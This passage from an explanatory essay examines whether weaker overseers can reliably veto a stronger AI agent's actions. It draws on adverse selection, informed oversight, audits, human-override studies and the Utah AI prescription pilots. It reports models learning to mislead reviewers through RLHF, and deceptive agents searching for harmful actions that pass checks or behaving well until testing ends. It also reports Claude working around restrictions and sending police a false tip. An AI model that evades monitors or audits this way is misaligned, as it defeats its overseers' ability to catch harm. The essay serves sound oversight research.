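| | Outpredicting the agent | Checking an answer | Vetoing an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the overseer know? | The direction of the agent's errors | Whether the answer passes a stated test | Whether the action is likely to turn out worse for people than the default |
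| Who supplies the candidate? | The overseer, who makes a rival forecast | The agent | The agent supplies the action, and the overseer or the system's designers choose the default |
| Which error matters? | The average error over many forecasts | Accepting a wrong answer, while rejecting a right one costs another attempt | Misses, especially irreversible ones, and false alarms when the default is costly |
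| Can the agent help? | Hardly, because its forecasts already reflect whatever it could reveal | Yes, with a witness or by answering questions | Yes, if it reveals a route to harm or proves a precise safety claim, but the overseer must decide which claims matter |

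## What changes when the stronger agent chooses what the overseer sees?

How often an overseer errs depends on which actions it has to judge. An overseer that catches 95% of harmful actions in a random sample may catch far fewer when the agent decides what to propose. Economists call this problem adverse selection. It arises when one party chooses which cases reach a checker and knows more about them than the checker does. For example, people who know they are ill are more eager to buy health insurance, so an insurer who bases premiums on the average person's health will lose money. Companies that commit fraud likewise choose what to show their auditors.

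How much this selection hurts an overseer depends on what the agent is trying to do. An honest agent proposes what it thinks is best for people and is sometimes wrong. An agent that optimises for approval proposes whatever the overseer will rate highest. A deceptive agent has an aim the overseer would reject, and looks for a harmful action the overseer won't veto.

Suppose an agent can think of 500 harmful actions and 500 harmless ones. The overseer's check misses 1% of harmful actions picked at random, and each harmful action passes or fails independently of the others.

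| Agent | What it proposes | Chance that a harmful action gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Errs honestly | One of the 1,000 actions, picked blindly at worst | 0.5% |
| Optimises for approval | The action the overseer rates highest | Anywhere from about 0% to 99.3%, depending on whether the overseer overrates harmful actions |
| Means to deceive | A harmful action that passes, if there is one | 99.3% |

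The last figure is 1 − 0.99^500, the chance that at least one of the 500 harmful actions would pass. The check is equally accurate in all three rows, so its average accuracy is a poor guide to how safe it is once an agent searches for what passes. To keep the deceptive agent's chance of getting a harmful action through below 1%, the check could miss only about 1 in 50,000 harmful actions, or about 1 in 5 million if the agent searched through 50,000 candidates instead of 500.

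The example is too pessimistic if many of the candidates are variations on the same trick. If the 500 actions fell into 50 groups, and everything in a group passed or failed together, the chance would be 39%. The example also assumes that the agent can search in private. An agent that had to submit each harmful action to learn the verdict would receive 99 vetoes on average before its first success, and a sensible overseer would shut it down long before that. To avoid this, the agent has to predict the overseer's verdicts, which it is good at. Even imperfect predictions would help. If half of the harmful actions it expects to pass do pass, a single attempt succeeds 50% of the time instead of 1%. The overseer would still catch the other half, so it benefits somewhat from keeping its checks secret or changing them often.

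### Honest errors and the optimizer's curse

Choosing the option that looks best tends to favour overrated options, even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a person who chooses this way should expect to be disappointed on average, even if each estimate is unbiased.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their simplest example. Three projects are all worth zero, and an analyst's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the three is too high by 0.85 on average. With ten projects, the figure is 1.54.

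The general proof takes one line. Let V be an estimate and μ the true value, let i be the option with the highest estimate, and let j be the option that is truly best. Then

V_i − μ_i ≥ V_i − μ_j ≥ V_j − μ_j.

The first step holds because μ_j is the highest true value, and the second because V_i is the highest estimate. The estimates are unbiased, so the right-hand side averages zero and the disappointment on the left averages at least zero.

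The same thing happens to an overseer when the agent sends it the most promising of several plans. Suppose there are ten plans, each worth −1 compared with the default action, and the overseer's estimates are unbiased with a standard deviation of one. The overseer would mistake a randomly chosen plan for an improvement 16% of the time, but this rises to 82% if the agent shows it whichever plan the overseer would rate highest.

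Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate towards what one expected beforehand, which they call "disciplined skepticism". If plans of this kind are usually worth about −1, with a standard deviation of one, an overseer whose analysis gives +0.54 should treat the plan as worth −0.23 and veto it. Ben-Haim objects that people may not know where to get the probabilities that this adjustment needs. A worse problem arises if the agent knows the plans' true values and picks the worst of those that look good to the overseer, because the overseer's past experience of plans with the same rating then no longer applies. The adjustment does work when the agent picks plans by how good they look to the overseer.

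Honest errors also build up when an overseer sends work back until something passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for this. If each attempt has a chance s of passing the check, and a chance a of passing and being correct, the chance of ending up with a correct answer after at most N attempts is

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Suppose the check passes 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the agent gets a task right half the time, a is 0.45 and s is 0.5. Allowing more attempts makes it more likely that an answer passes, but the chance of a correct answer never exceeds 90%. If the agent gets a task right only 5% of the time, that limit falls to 32%, and it takes about seven attempts on average before anything passes. A pass after many failures is therefore a reason for suspicion, even though the check is no less accurate.

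Language models show this pattern. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, sorted mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed before one of its answers passed an automatic check. Human experts then graded a sample of the passing answers and judged 28% wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two AI judges noticed far fewer of these errors, marking only 13% and 24% of the answers in the last group as wrong.

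Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan had earlier calculated, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), how many attempts are worth making when a wrong program that passes its tests does some harm. The best number was often below ten even if computing power was free, and it was zero for weak models whose mistakes did enough harm.

Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that passed the tests were less often wrong when a stronger model had written them, but Iyengar found that a more capable model's wrong programs are more likely to pass. Both can be true. Suppose a weak model is wrong half the time and gets 10% of its errors past the tests, while a strong one is wrong 5% of the time and gets 20% past. If correct programs always pass, 9% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 1% of the strong model's. So an overseer benefits from a stronger agent that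 makes only honest mistakes, as long as those mistakes become rarer faster than they become harder to catch.

Adding more checkers may not help much, because the same errors tend to fool all of them. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. If each judge had an independent 50% chance of being fooled, only 14% of wrong answers would do so. A majority vote can even make matters worse if it raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a larger factor than the rate for right ones. This happened with the AI judges on the mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

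### Agents that optimise for approval

An agent trained to win approval may learn to produce convincing errors even if no one intends it to. Wen, Zhong and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model to give answers people rate highly, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They asked people to judge a model's answers from before and after this training. Some had three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, and others had ten minutes to judge a program.

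After the model was trained, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its answers, but the answers were barely more accurate. When the model was wrong about a passage, people accepted its answer 65% of the time, up from 41%. For incorrect programs, the acceptance rate rose by 18 points. The model had learned to cherry-pick evidence from the passages or make it up. Its programs had become harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that reviewers look for.

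The models were small even for 2024, and reviewers with more time might have done better. But the reviewers' situation was close to a busy overseer's, and the training used ordinary methods. In the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because the reviewers usually wrote only two or three simple tests. The model learned to pass the kind of tests reviewers wrote, and its incorrect programs then passed their checks more often.

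Selection can have a similar effect without any training. Developers often have a model write many answers, discard those that a safety filter rejects, and return the remaining answer that a second model scores highest for quality. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) uses the term "safety hacking" for cases where this procedure returns an unsafe answer that passed the filter. In the paper's simulation, 39% of candidates were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter rejected the rest. The quality scores were much less accurate for the unsafe answers. With one candidate, about 2% of the returned answers were unsafe. With 8,192 candidates, almost all were unsafe, because the highest score nearly always belonged to an unsafe answer that the scorer had badly overrated. Picking at random from the answers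 that passed kept the rate near 2%.

The effect was weaker with real language models, and its direction depended on the scoring model. Wachi and colleagues drew up to 256 answers to each of 714 prompts designed to elicit harmful responses, and used another AI classifier to judge which answers were actually unsafe. As the number of candidates rose from one to 256, the unsafe share of returned answers rose from 9.1% to 13.4% with one scoring model but fell to 6.8% with another, even though both ranked the same answers after the same filter. Searching through more candidates is dangerous only when the score tends to overrate harmful actions that pass the filter, but an overseer may not know whether its own ratings do that.

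The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a model's score can keep rising under heavy optimisation while its real quality stalls and then declines. Repairing the check may help only temporarily. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that later optimisation responds to the repair, so the agent may then exploit the remaining flaws.

### When the agent intends to deceive

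An agent that means to deceive also has a reason to weaken the veto. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an agent certain of its goals benefits if people become less likely to use their veto, while one unsure of its goals may prefer to defer to them. How common either kind will be is contested.

The stronger agent may also behave well until the overseer's mistakes matter most. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this kind of failure is hard to observe when an agent isn't optimising strongly, and that an adversary would prefer to wait until testing is over. An overseer that measures its miss rate on the agent's ordinary proposals would therefore learn little about how likely it is to miss a proposal the agent chose for its chance of getting through.

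### What the overseer would have to know

Paul Christiano posed a more general version of this problem, known as informed oversight: how can an overseer reward an agent for good actions when the agent knows things about those actions that the overseer doesn't? Arbital's *Informed oversight* answers in terms of efficiency. Let R(a) be the overseer's rating of action a, and H(a) how good the action really is for people. The rating is efficient relative to the agent if the agent cannot predict the direction of its error, so that by the agent's own lights

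E[R(a) − H(a)] = 0

for every action it could propose. If this holds, an agent that wants high ratings can do no better than to choose the action it believes is best for people.

Two ideal reasoners would meet this condition fairly easily. Suppose the agent and the overseer are both perfect Bayesians, meaning that they start with the same beliefs and draw every correct conclusion from their evidence. Let G be the agent's evidence and O the overseer's, and suppose O contains everything in G and more. The overseer rates an action at E[H(a) | O]. The agent's best forecast of that rating is then

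E[ E[H(a) | O] | G ] = E[H(a) | G],

which is also its best estimate of how good the action is. The agent can't find an overrated action, because the overseer has already taken into account anything that would reveal the error.

For this to work, the overseer has to know everything relevant that the agent knows. Knowing more overall isn't enough. Tong's warehouse supervisor might know many things the robot doesn't, but a robot seeking her approval could still have exploited her ignorance of the failing bracket.

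Even seeing the same evidence as the agent is not enough for real overseers, because they don't draw every correct conclusion from it. The agent may find an argument that the overseer has never considered. Arbital illustrates this with a large, partly completed Sudoku that, unlike published puzzles, has many solutions. An overseer smarter than the agent wants a set of entries that belongs to some full solution. The agent solves the whole puzzle and hands over part of its answer. The overseer can solve the puzzle too, but it will probably find a different solution, so it can't tell whether the agent's entries are correct. An overseer weaker than the agent will presumably face this problem more often.

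A commenter on the Arbital page notes that the agent could settle the matter by revealing the rest of its solution. In Arbital's other, harder example, the overseer wants pictures of cats with no hidden messages but cannot detect such messages. It has to give every picture the same score, so it either rewards pictures with hidden messages or fails to reward those without. Revealing a hidden message would prove that a picture is bad, but there is no short proof that a picture is good. The commenter therefore asks how an overseer could get an agent to supply the arguments against its own proposal.

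### The market analogy in reverse

In the argument from markets, the agent was the market and people were the traders who could not find a mispriced share. Informed oversight reverses these roles, with the overseer setting prices by rating every action the agent might propose and the agent trading against them, looking for a mispricing.

Suppose a dealer offers $100 for any watch of a certain make. Half of these watches are worth $90 and half are worth $110, so the offer is right on average. But if the owners know what their watches are worth, only the owners of $90 watches will sell, and the dealer loses $10 each time. Estimating the average value more precisely would not help, because the estimate was already correct. The dealer can cut the offer to $90 and stop losing money, but will then never buy one of the better watches. An overseer that raises its standards against an informed agent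 faces the same trade-off, since it also rejects good actions that it cannot distinguish from bad ones.

An agent would struggle to exploit an overseer whose ratings were as accurate as the share prices of large companies. But those prices owe much of their accuracy to thousands of competing traders, and an overseer usually works alone or in a small team. When the overseer overrates an action, there are no competitors to correct the mistake. The agent can exploit it and has no reason to point it out, so the overseer may not find out until the harm has happened.

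A veto makes the overseer's position somewhat easier, since an overseer that badly undervalues harmless actions can still prevent every disaster. But it will fail to prevent one if it rates even one catastrophic action above the default and the agent wants to take that action and can find it.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

An overseer that can see how the agent chose an action may learn whatever the agent knew, which would address the problem directly. Something like this may be necessary. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that, for some models, no outside filter much weaker than the model can reliably block harmful use. But Arbital points out that the overseer would need to understand how the agent's mind works, which is demanding.

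The overseer could instead reward the agent for explaining itself. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* examines a proposal to add a bonus for informative explanations to the overseer's rating of the action. This can fail when a good explanation would lower that rating. Suppose an action gets 8 points if the overseer doesn't know about its side effects and 2 if it does, and a full explanation earns a bonus of 3. The agent then gets 5 points for explaining fully and 8 for saying nothing. A bonus above 6 would fix this case, but a large bonus encourages the agent to choose actions because they are interesting to explain.

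Looking for signs of deception will not catch an agent that misleads the overseer without intending to. Training can favour a habit that happens to exploit a flaw in the overseer's judgement, even if the agent never reasons about the overseer. Wen and colleagues tried a method that reads a model's internal activity and had detected deliberately planted bad behaviour almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance on misleading answers that had emerged from ordinary training. To catch such errors, an overseer needs to know what the agent knows about the action, not just whether it has bad intentions.

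### Limiting how hard the agent searches

If the danger comes from searching for the highest-rated action, designers could make the agent search less. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by how well they seem to serve the goal, then picks one at random from, say, the top 10% instead of taking the best.

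The quantilizer chooses only from the top 10% of actions, so each of those is at most ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of drawing from the base distribution. If 1 in 100,000 of a person's likely actions would be catastrophic, at most 1 in 10,000 of the quantilizer's will be, however badly its goal overrates catastrophes. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is almost certainly fine, but an agent that optimised as hard as it could might pick the rotten one.

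The bound is less reassuring over many actions because the risks accumulate. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per action, a million actions could include 100 catastrophes. MIRI notes that Taylor found quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and that the design depends heavily on the base distribution. A person's ordinary actions may also be a poor guide to what is safe for a machine with different powers.

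Wachi and colleagues tested another way of limiting the search, by spreading the system's choices more widely over the answers that pass the filter. This prevented most of the damage in their simulation, but with real models the benefit depended on the scorer. When the scorer happened to favour safe answers, the restricted system returned unsafe ones 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for the system that took the highest-scoring answer. The restriction also could not remove unsafe answers that the filter had let through.

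Limiting the search may also make the agent less useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects the loss of performance to be too large for the method to be worthwhile. It describes an alternative in which training rewards only short-term results and uses an overseer's approval to represent the longer term, so the agent has less reason to develop elaborate plans for gaming its reward. The loss is not always large, however. Rao and colleagues trained models on mathematics using two attempts per problem and corrected versions of the failed attempts. These models did at least as well as those trained on the best of 16 attempts, with about a fifth of the computing power. But the corrections relied on known right answers, which an overseer of novel plans would not have.

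### Random audits

An overseer that can't examine every action closely could examine a few at random and punish the agent heavily for any harm it finds. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* shows that even a small chance of detection can be enough if the penalty is proportionally larger when the chance is smaller. If a forbidden action would gain the agent 10 points and an audit has a 1% chance of exposing it, then with any penalty above 1,000 points the agent loses on average by taking the action. The page quotes the philosopher Jeremy Bentham making the same argument about criminal punishment.

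Audits deter agents that expect to gain from actions they know are forbidden. They don't deter honest errors, although they may uncover some. Large penalties also make false alarms more harmful. If an audit wrongly condemns 1 in 500 harmless actions and the penalty is 1,000 points, the agent loses an average of 2 points per harmless action, so it may avoid useful work that earns less than 2 points.

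Adverse selection affects audits too, because an agent would prefer the forbidden actions that an audit is least likely to expose. If some of these have only a 0.01% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 0.1 points, far below the gain of 10. The designers would have to set the penalty high enough to deter the actions that are hardest to detect, which are also the ones they know least about. No penalty would deter an agent that expects its action to put it beyond the overseer's reach.

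### Refusing what the overseer can't understand

The overseer's simplest defence is to veto anything the agent cannot explain to the overseer's satisfaction. This requires no access to the agent's internal workings and no limit on its search. For instance, an overseer who insisted on understanding the Sudoku entries would have either received the full solution or refused the work.

The rule blocks some good actions, because an agent may know from experience that something works without being able to say why. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieved pain. An overseer could allow such actions if they had a good record in earlier trials. But a deceptive agent could behave well in trials, and nobody can safely test an action that might cause irreversible harm.

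The rule also depends on the overseer knowing when it has understood. The agent chooses the explanation as well as the action, so it can search for explanations that satisfy the overseer. The reviewers in Wen and colleagues' experiment often accepted wrong answers with confidence after reading the model's arguments for them. Requiring an explanation is safest when the overseer can check each step against facts that the agent doesn't control. If the overseer can only judge whether the explanation sounds right, the requirement may make a harmful proposal more persuasive.

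## How well do people use the power to overrule a better predictor?

People have been overruling statistical formulas for decades, and researchers have measured how often this improves on the formulas' predictions. Because a formula doesn't seek approval or hide anything, these studies show how well people use the power to overrule a better predictor when it isn't working against them.

### Knowing something the formula doesn't

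The psychologist Paul Meehl started much of this research with his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a preface from 1996, in which Meehl reported that reviewers had collected 136 studies comparing experts' judgement with a formula. The experts did better in no more than 5% of them.

But Meehl also described a case in which anyone should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and you know that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so you should ignore its forecast, even if you aren't good at predicting cinema visits in general.

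It is hard to tell strong evidence, such as a broken leg, from a hunch. A 90% chance of a cinema visit means odds of 9 to 1. For a night at home to become more likely than a visit, new evidence has to be more than nine times as likely when the professor is staying in as when the professor is going out. A broken leg easily meets this standard. If the professor only looks tired, and looks tired twice as often before a night at home as before a cinema visit, the chance of a visit falls only to 82%. The more confident a reliable formula is, the stronger the evidence needed to overturn its forecast. An overseer with a veto can act on weaker evidence when a miss would do far more harm than a false alarm, but the evidence still has to distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones.

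### Judges who overrule an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States, who decide whether defendants go home before trial. The law lets them consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on both risks and recommends release or detention. Judges see the scores and can overrule the recommendation. They also see information the algorithm doesn't use, such as a detailed description of the charges.

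Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a strict judge who releases few people will usually see less misconduct than a lenient one with the same skill. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

Estimating how the algorithm would have done alone is difficult because the judge detained some low-scoring defendants, and nobody could observe what those defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants, and they released different shares of them. Suppose that, among defendants below a certain score, judges who release 80% see a misconduct rate of 12%, and judges who release 90% see 13%. Extending this trend to 100% suggests that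 the rate would be 14% if the algorithm decided alone and released everyone below that score.

On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among people released by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, which just added up points for factors such as age and previous arrests. Nearly 70% could have had less misconduct by choosing their overrides with a coin flip.

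The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They were about as experienced as their colleagues and no stricter or more lenient, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also overruled the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used facts the algorithm didn't have. Angelova and colleagues tested this by building a second algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions from the information available to the first. The better judges outperformed this imitation, so their extra information was helping. The weaker judges did worse than the imitation, which suggests that they were mostly adding noise.

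In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk people in other cases, even though that arrest was almost no evidence about those defendants. Misconduct among the people they released did not detectably change.

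Detaining someone whom the algorithm would release resembles a veto, but the study's main result also covers judges who released people the algorithm would have detained. That result holds the release rate fixed, so every extra detention has to be matched by an extra release. An overseer that can only stop actions doesn't have to allow another action each time it stops one. The study is therefore a good test of whether judges can tell who is risky, but it doesn't measure the benefit of simply being more cautious.

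Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only new violent crime, and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. This suggests that the judges were not simply accepting more missed court dates to prevent the worst crimes.

The cited research from other fields is also mostly discouraging. Managers who often overruled a hiring test ended up with worse employees. When doctors departed from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat, differences between patients did not justify most of the departures. But doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other people do, perhaps because they know more about when the guidelines don't apply.

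### Planners who adjust sales forecasts

Businesses produce much larger records of people correcting a formula. Software forecasts how many units of a product will sell, and a planner can change the number before the company orders stock. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Planners had adjusted 75% of them and were too confident that their changes would help. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, while small ones made little difference or made forecasts worse. But *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* found that adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of four companies.

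*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments to the software's forecasts typically improved them for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse, whereas downward ones usually improved it, especially when large. There was little evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked, and they often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. In a conference abstract on the same data, Fildes and Goodwin mention a large error in the previous forecast and a bias towards optimism among the possible reasons for an adjustment.

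Large downward adjustments resemble vetoes in that a planner can improve the forecast with only a rough idea of the outcome. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 1,000 units, and the planner learns that a big customer is leaving and cuts the forecast to 600. This reduces the error as long as sales come in below 800. A planner who cuts the forecast to 980 reduces the error only if sales are below 990. If sales often miss the forecast by hundreds of units, the smaller cut is about as likely to increase the error as to reduce it, and it changes the error by at most 20 units.

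The same arithmetic applies to upward adjustments, so the difference between the two directions must come from something else. Planners who hope for strong sales may raise a forecast on thin evidence but cut it sharply only when they have a good reason. Large cuts would then include more broken-leg cases, in which the planner knows something important that the software doesn't. This is only a guess, and it fits poorly with the finding that planners made little use of outside information. Alternatively, the software's forecasts may have been too high in these cases, so almost any cut would have helped.

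Adjusting a forecast differs from vetoing an action in other ways too. A planner who replaces 1,000 with 600 is making a rival forecast, which a veto doesn't require, so the study measures how well planners outpredict the software. Planners also see how many units the company sold, so they can learn from bad adjustments, whereas an overseer who vetoes an action may never find out whether it was harmless, because it never happens. And a lower number isn't always the safe choice, since a hospital that orders too little of a drug may run out.

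### Better advice, less attention

People who can recognise a predictor's mistake still have to look for it. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people look less carefully when an AI system gives better advice. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview. They were told to judge only mathematical ability. The applications were based on real people who had taken an international skills test, so Dell'Acqua could check each decision against a test score.

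Some recruiters worked alone, and others received recommendations that were right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. Those who received recommendations knew how accurate their system was. The recruiters first practised on 12 applications with feedback, then reviewed the remaining 32 without it. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. A website recorded how long they spent on each application and which parts they opened.

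Recruiters with the 85% system made less accurate decisions than those with the 75% system. They spent less time on each application and were more likely to accept the recommendation automatically. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, who used their own judgement to improve on the weaker system's advice. Recruiters with the weaker system also got better with practice.

The recruiters were not necessarily being lazy. In Dell'Acqua's model, a person can make the effort to find the right answer with certainty or follow the machine. Suppose the effort of checking is equivalent to a tenth of the value of a correct decision. If the machine is wrong 15% of the time, checking is worthwhile, and the person gets every case right. If the machine is wrong only 5% of the time, checking takes more effort than it is worth, so the person follows the machine and gets 5% of the decisions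 wrong. The better machine therefore makes the pair less accurate.

Checking for catastrophic errors can be worthwhile even if they are very rare. Suppose one action in 10,000 would destroy 1,000 hours of work, and a one-minute check would always catch it. Each check saves six minutes of work on average, so it is worth doing. But if the reviewer would bear only a tenth of the loss, each check takes a minute and saves the reviewer just 36 seconds on average. The reviewer then has a reason to stop paying attention, even though the organisation still needs the checks.

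### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Most of these studies, like the record of fund managers, measure average accuracy. A veto can be useful even if it lowers average accuracy, because preventing one disaster can justify many needless stops. The bail study partly addresses this problem by reporting results for violent crime, but those results are also averages. Few studies test whether people notice a single severe error after a long run of harmless actions.

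Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers using Claude Code, its programming agent, which can ask the user for permission before it runs a command (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

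The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, which blocked 89% of them. The table combines the two sets of results.

| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

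Adding the testers' refusals to the automated check would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%. The gain was small because the testers refused only 5% of the commands that the check missed, compared with about 15% of those it blocked.

The experiment may exaggerate how careless people are. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the results to support replacing most permission requests with the automated check. But ordinary users seem to pay little attention too. They approve 97% of permission requests, and 62% have at some point turned the requests off or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off. Anthropic had earlier called this problem "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

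Most commands are harmless, so an approval rate of 97% doesn't by itself show that people are careless. It is more worrying when combined with the testers' results. Suppose a reviewer refuses 3% of harmless commands and 13.6% of dangerous ones, and one command in 10,000 is dangerous. The refusals are then worthwhile only if a dangerous command does about 2,200 times as much harm as a needless refusal. For the overseer in the earlier example, which caught 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, the figure was 105. The comparison is rough because the reviewer's two rates come from different groups of people, and users refuse commands for many reasons besides danger.

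Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, and in 2.4% of those that used the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose which method to use and may have used them for different kinds of work.

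People are much more selective about plans. When Claude Code presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time. Plans are easier to judge in one respect, because users know what they want done, whereas judging a command often means working out what it will do to a computer. Plans also come up less often and at a natural pause in the work. Many of the rejections probably reflect users' preferences rather than danger, so they don't show that people would catch a harmful plan. But they suggest that people still use a veto when their judgment seems to be needed.

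Experience doesn't clearly make people more watchful. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on another Anthropic study, in which new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions. More experienced users gave it more freedom but did not intervene much more often. They may have learned which tasks were safe, or they may have become less attentive, as Dell'Acqua found among recruiters.

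### Actions that nobody was asked to approve

An overseer can veto only the actions it sees in time. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which its Claude models had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. Claude had submitted sensitive forms and accessed restricted data. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had minimal effects and considered them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

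In one case, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected webpages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police didn't know until Anthropic told them in October. They then found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) says the police criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident.

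Nobody reviewed this action before it happened, so no reviewer failed to recognise it as harmful. Most people, if asked, would have refused to let an AI system send police a false murder tip. The website's own spam filter kept the tip from doing more damage, and it didn't need to predict anything better than Claude to do so. But Anthropic could not have counted on every site to have such a filter.

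Anthropic attributed most of the incidents to what it calls persistence, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". If an agent responds to a veto this way, the overseer has to catch each new attempt at the same thing, and the chance of missing one grows with every try. To guard against this, Claude Code goes back to asking the user when its automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

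Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the incidents. This is less selective than reviewing each action, but it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the harmful ones. The company also said it was changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely.

### A veto that becomes a spot check

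Utah is testing how much human review an AI system needs when it prescribes medicine. In October 2026, the state approved a pilot in which a system from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

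Only the first stage gives physicians a veto over each prescription. In the second, they can correct a mistake and limit the damage, but the patient may already have used the medicine. In the third, they may never see the mistake. If physicians sampled 5% of prescriptions, for example, a harmful one would have a 95% chance of not being reviewed.

Relaxing the checks makes sense if the early results show that the system is safe, but a small number of patients can show this only roughly. If the first 100 patients produce no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 patients without one, the upper limit would be about 0.6%. To show that serious errors affect fewer than one patient in 10,000, Utah would need about 30,000 patients without one. These figures assume that the reviewing physicians catch every serious error, which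 is doubtful if they become as inattentive as Claude Code's testers.

An earlier Utah pilot covers a wider range of medicines. Its system, made by the company Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations.

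The physicians disagreed with roughly 6 or 7 of every 100 proposed renewals, so they were not approving everything automatically. But the sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. The agreement rate also doesn't show how often the system or the physicians were right. Both could have considered a harmful renewal safe, and either could have been wrong when they disagreed.

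Nolla's pilot has another protection in case a reviewer misses a mistake. Its system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A wrong choice could still irritate the skin or delay better treatment, but it could not put the patient on a dangerous dose of a heart drug.

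## What have tests of weaker overseers on stronger AI systems found?

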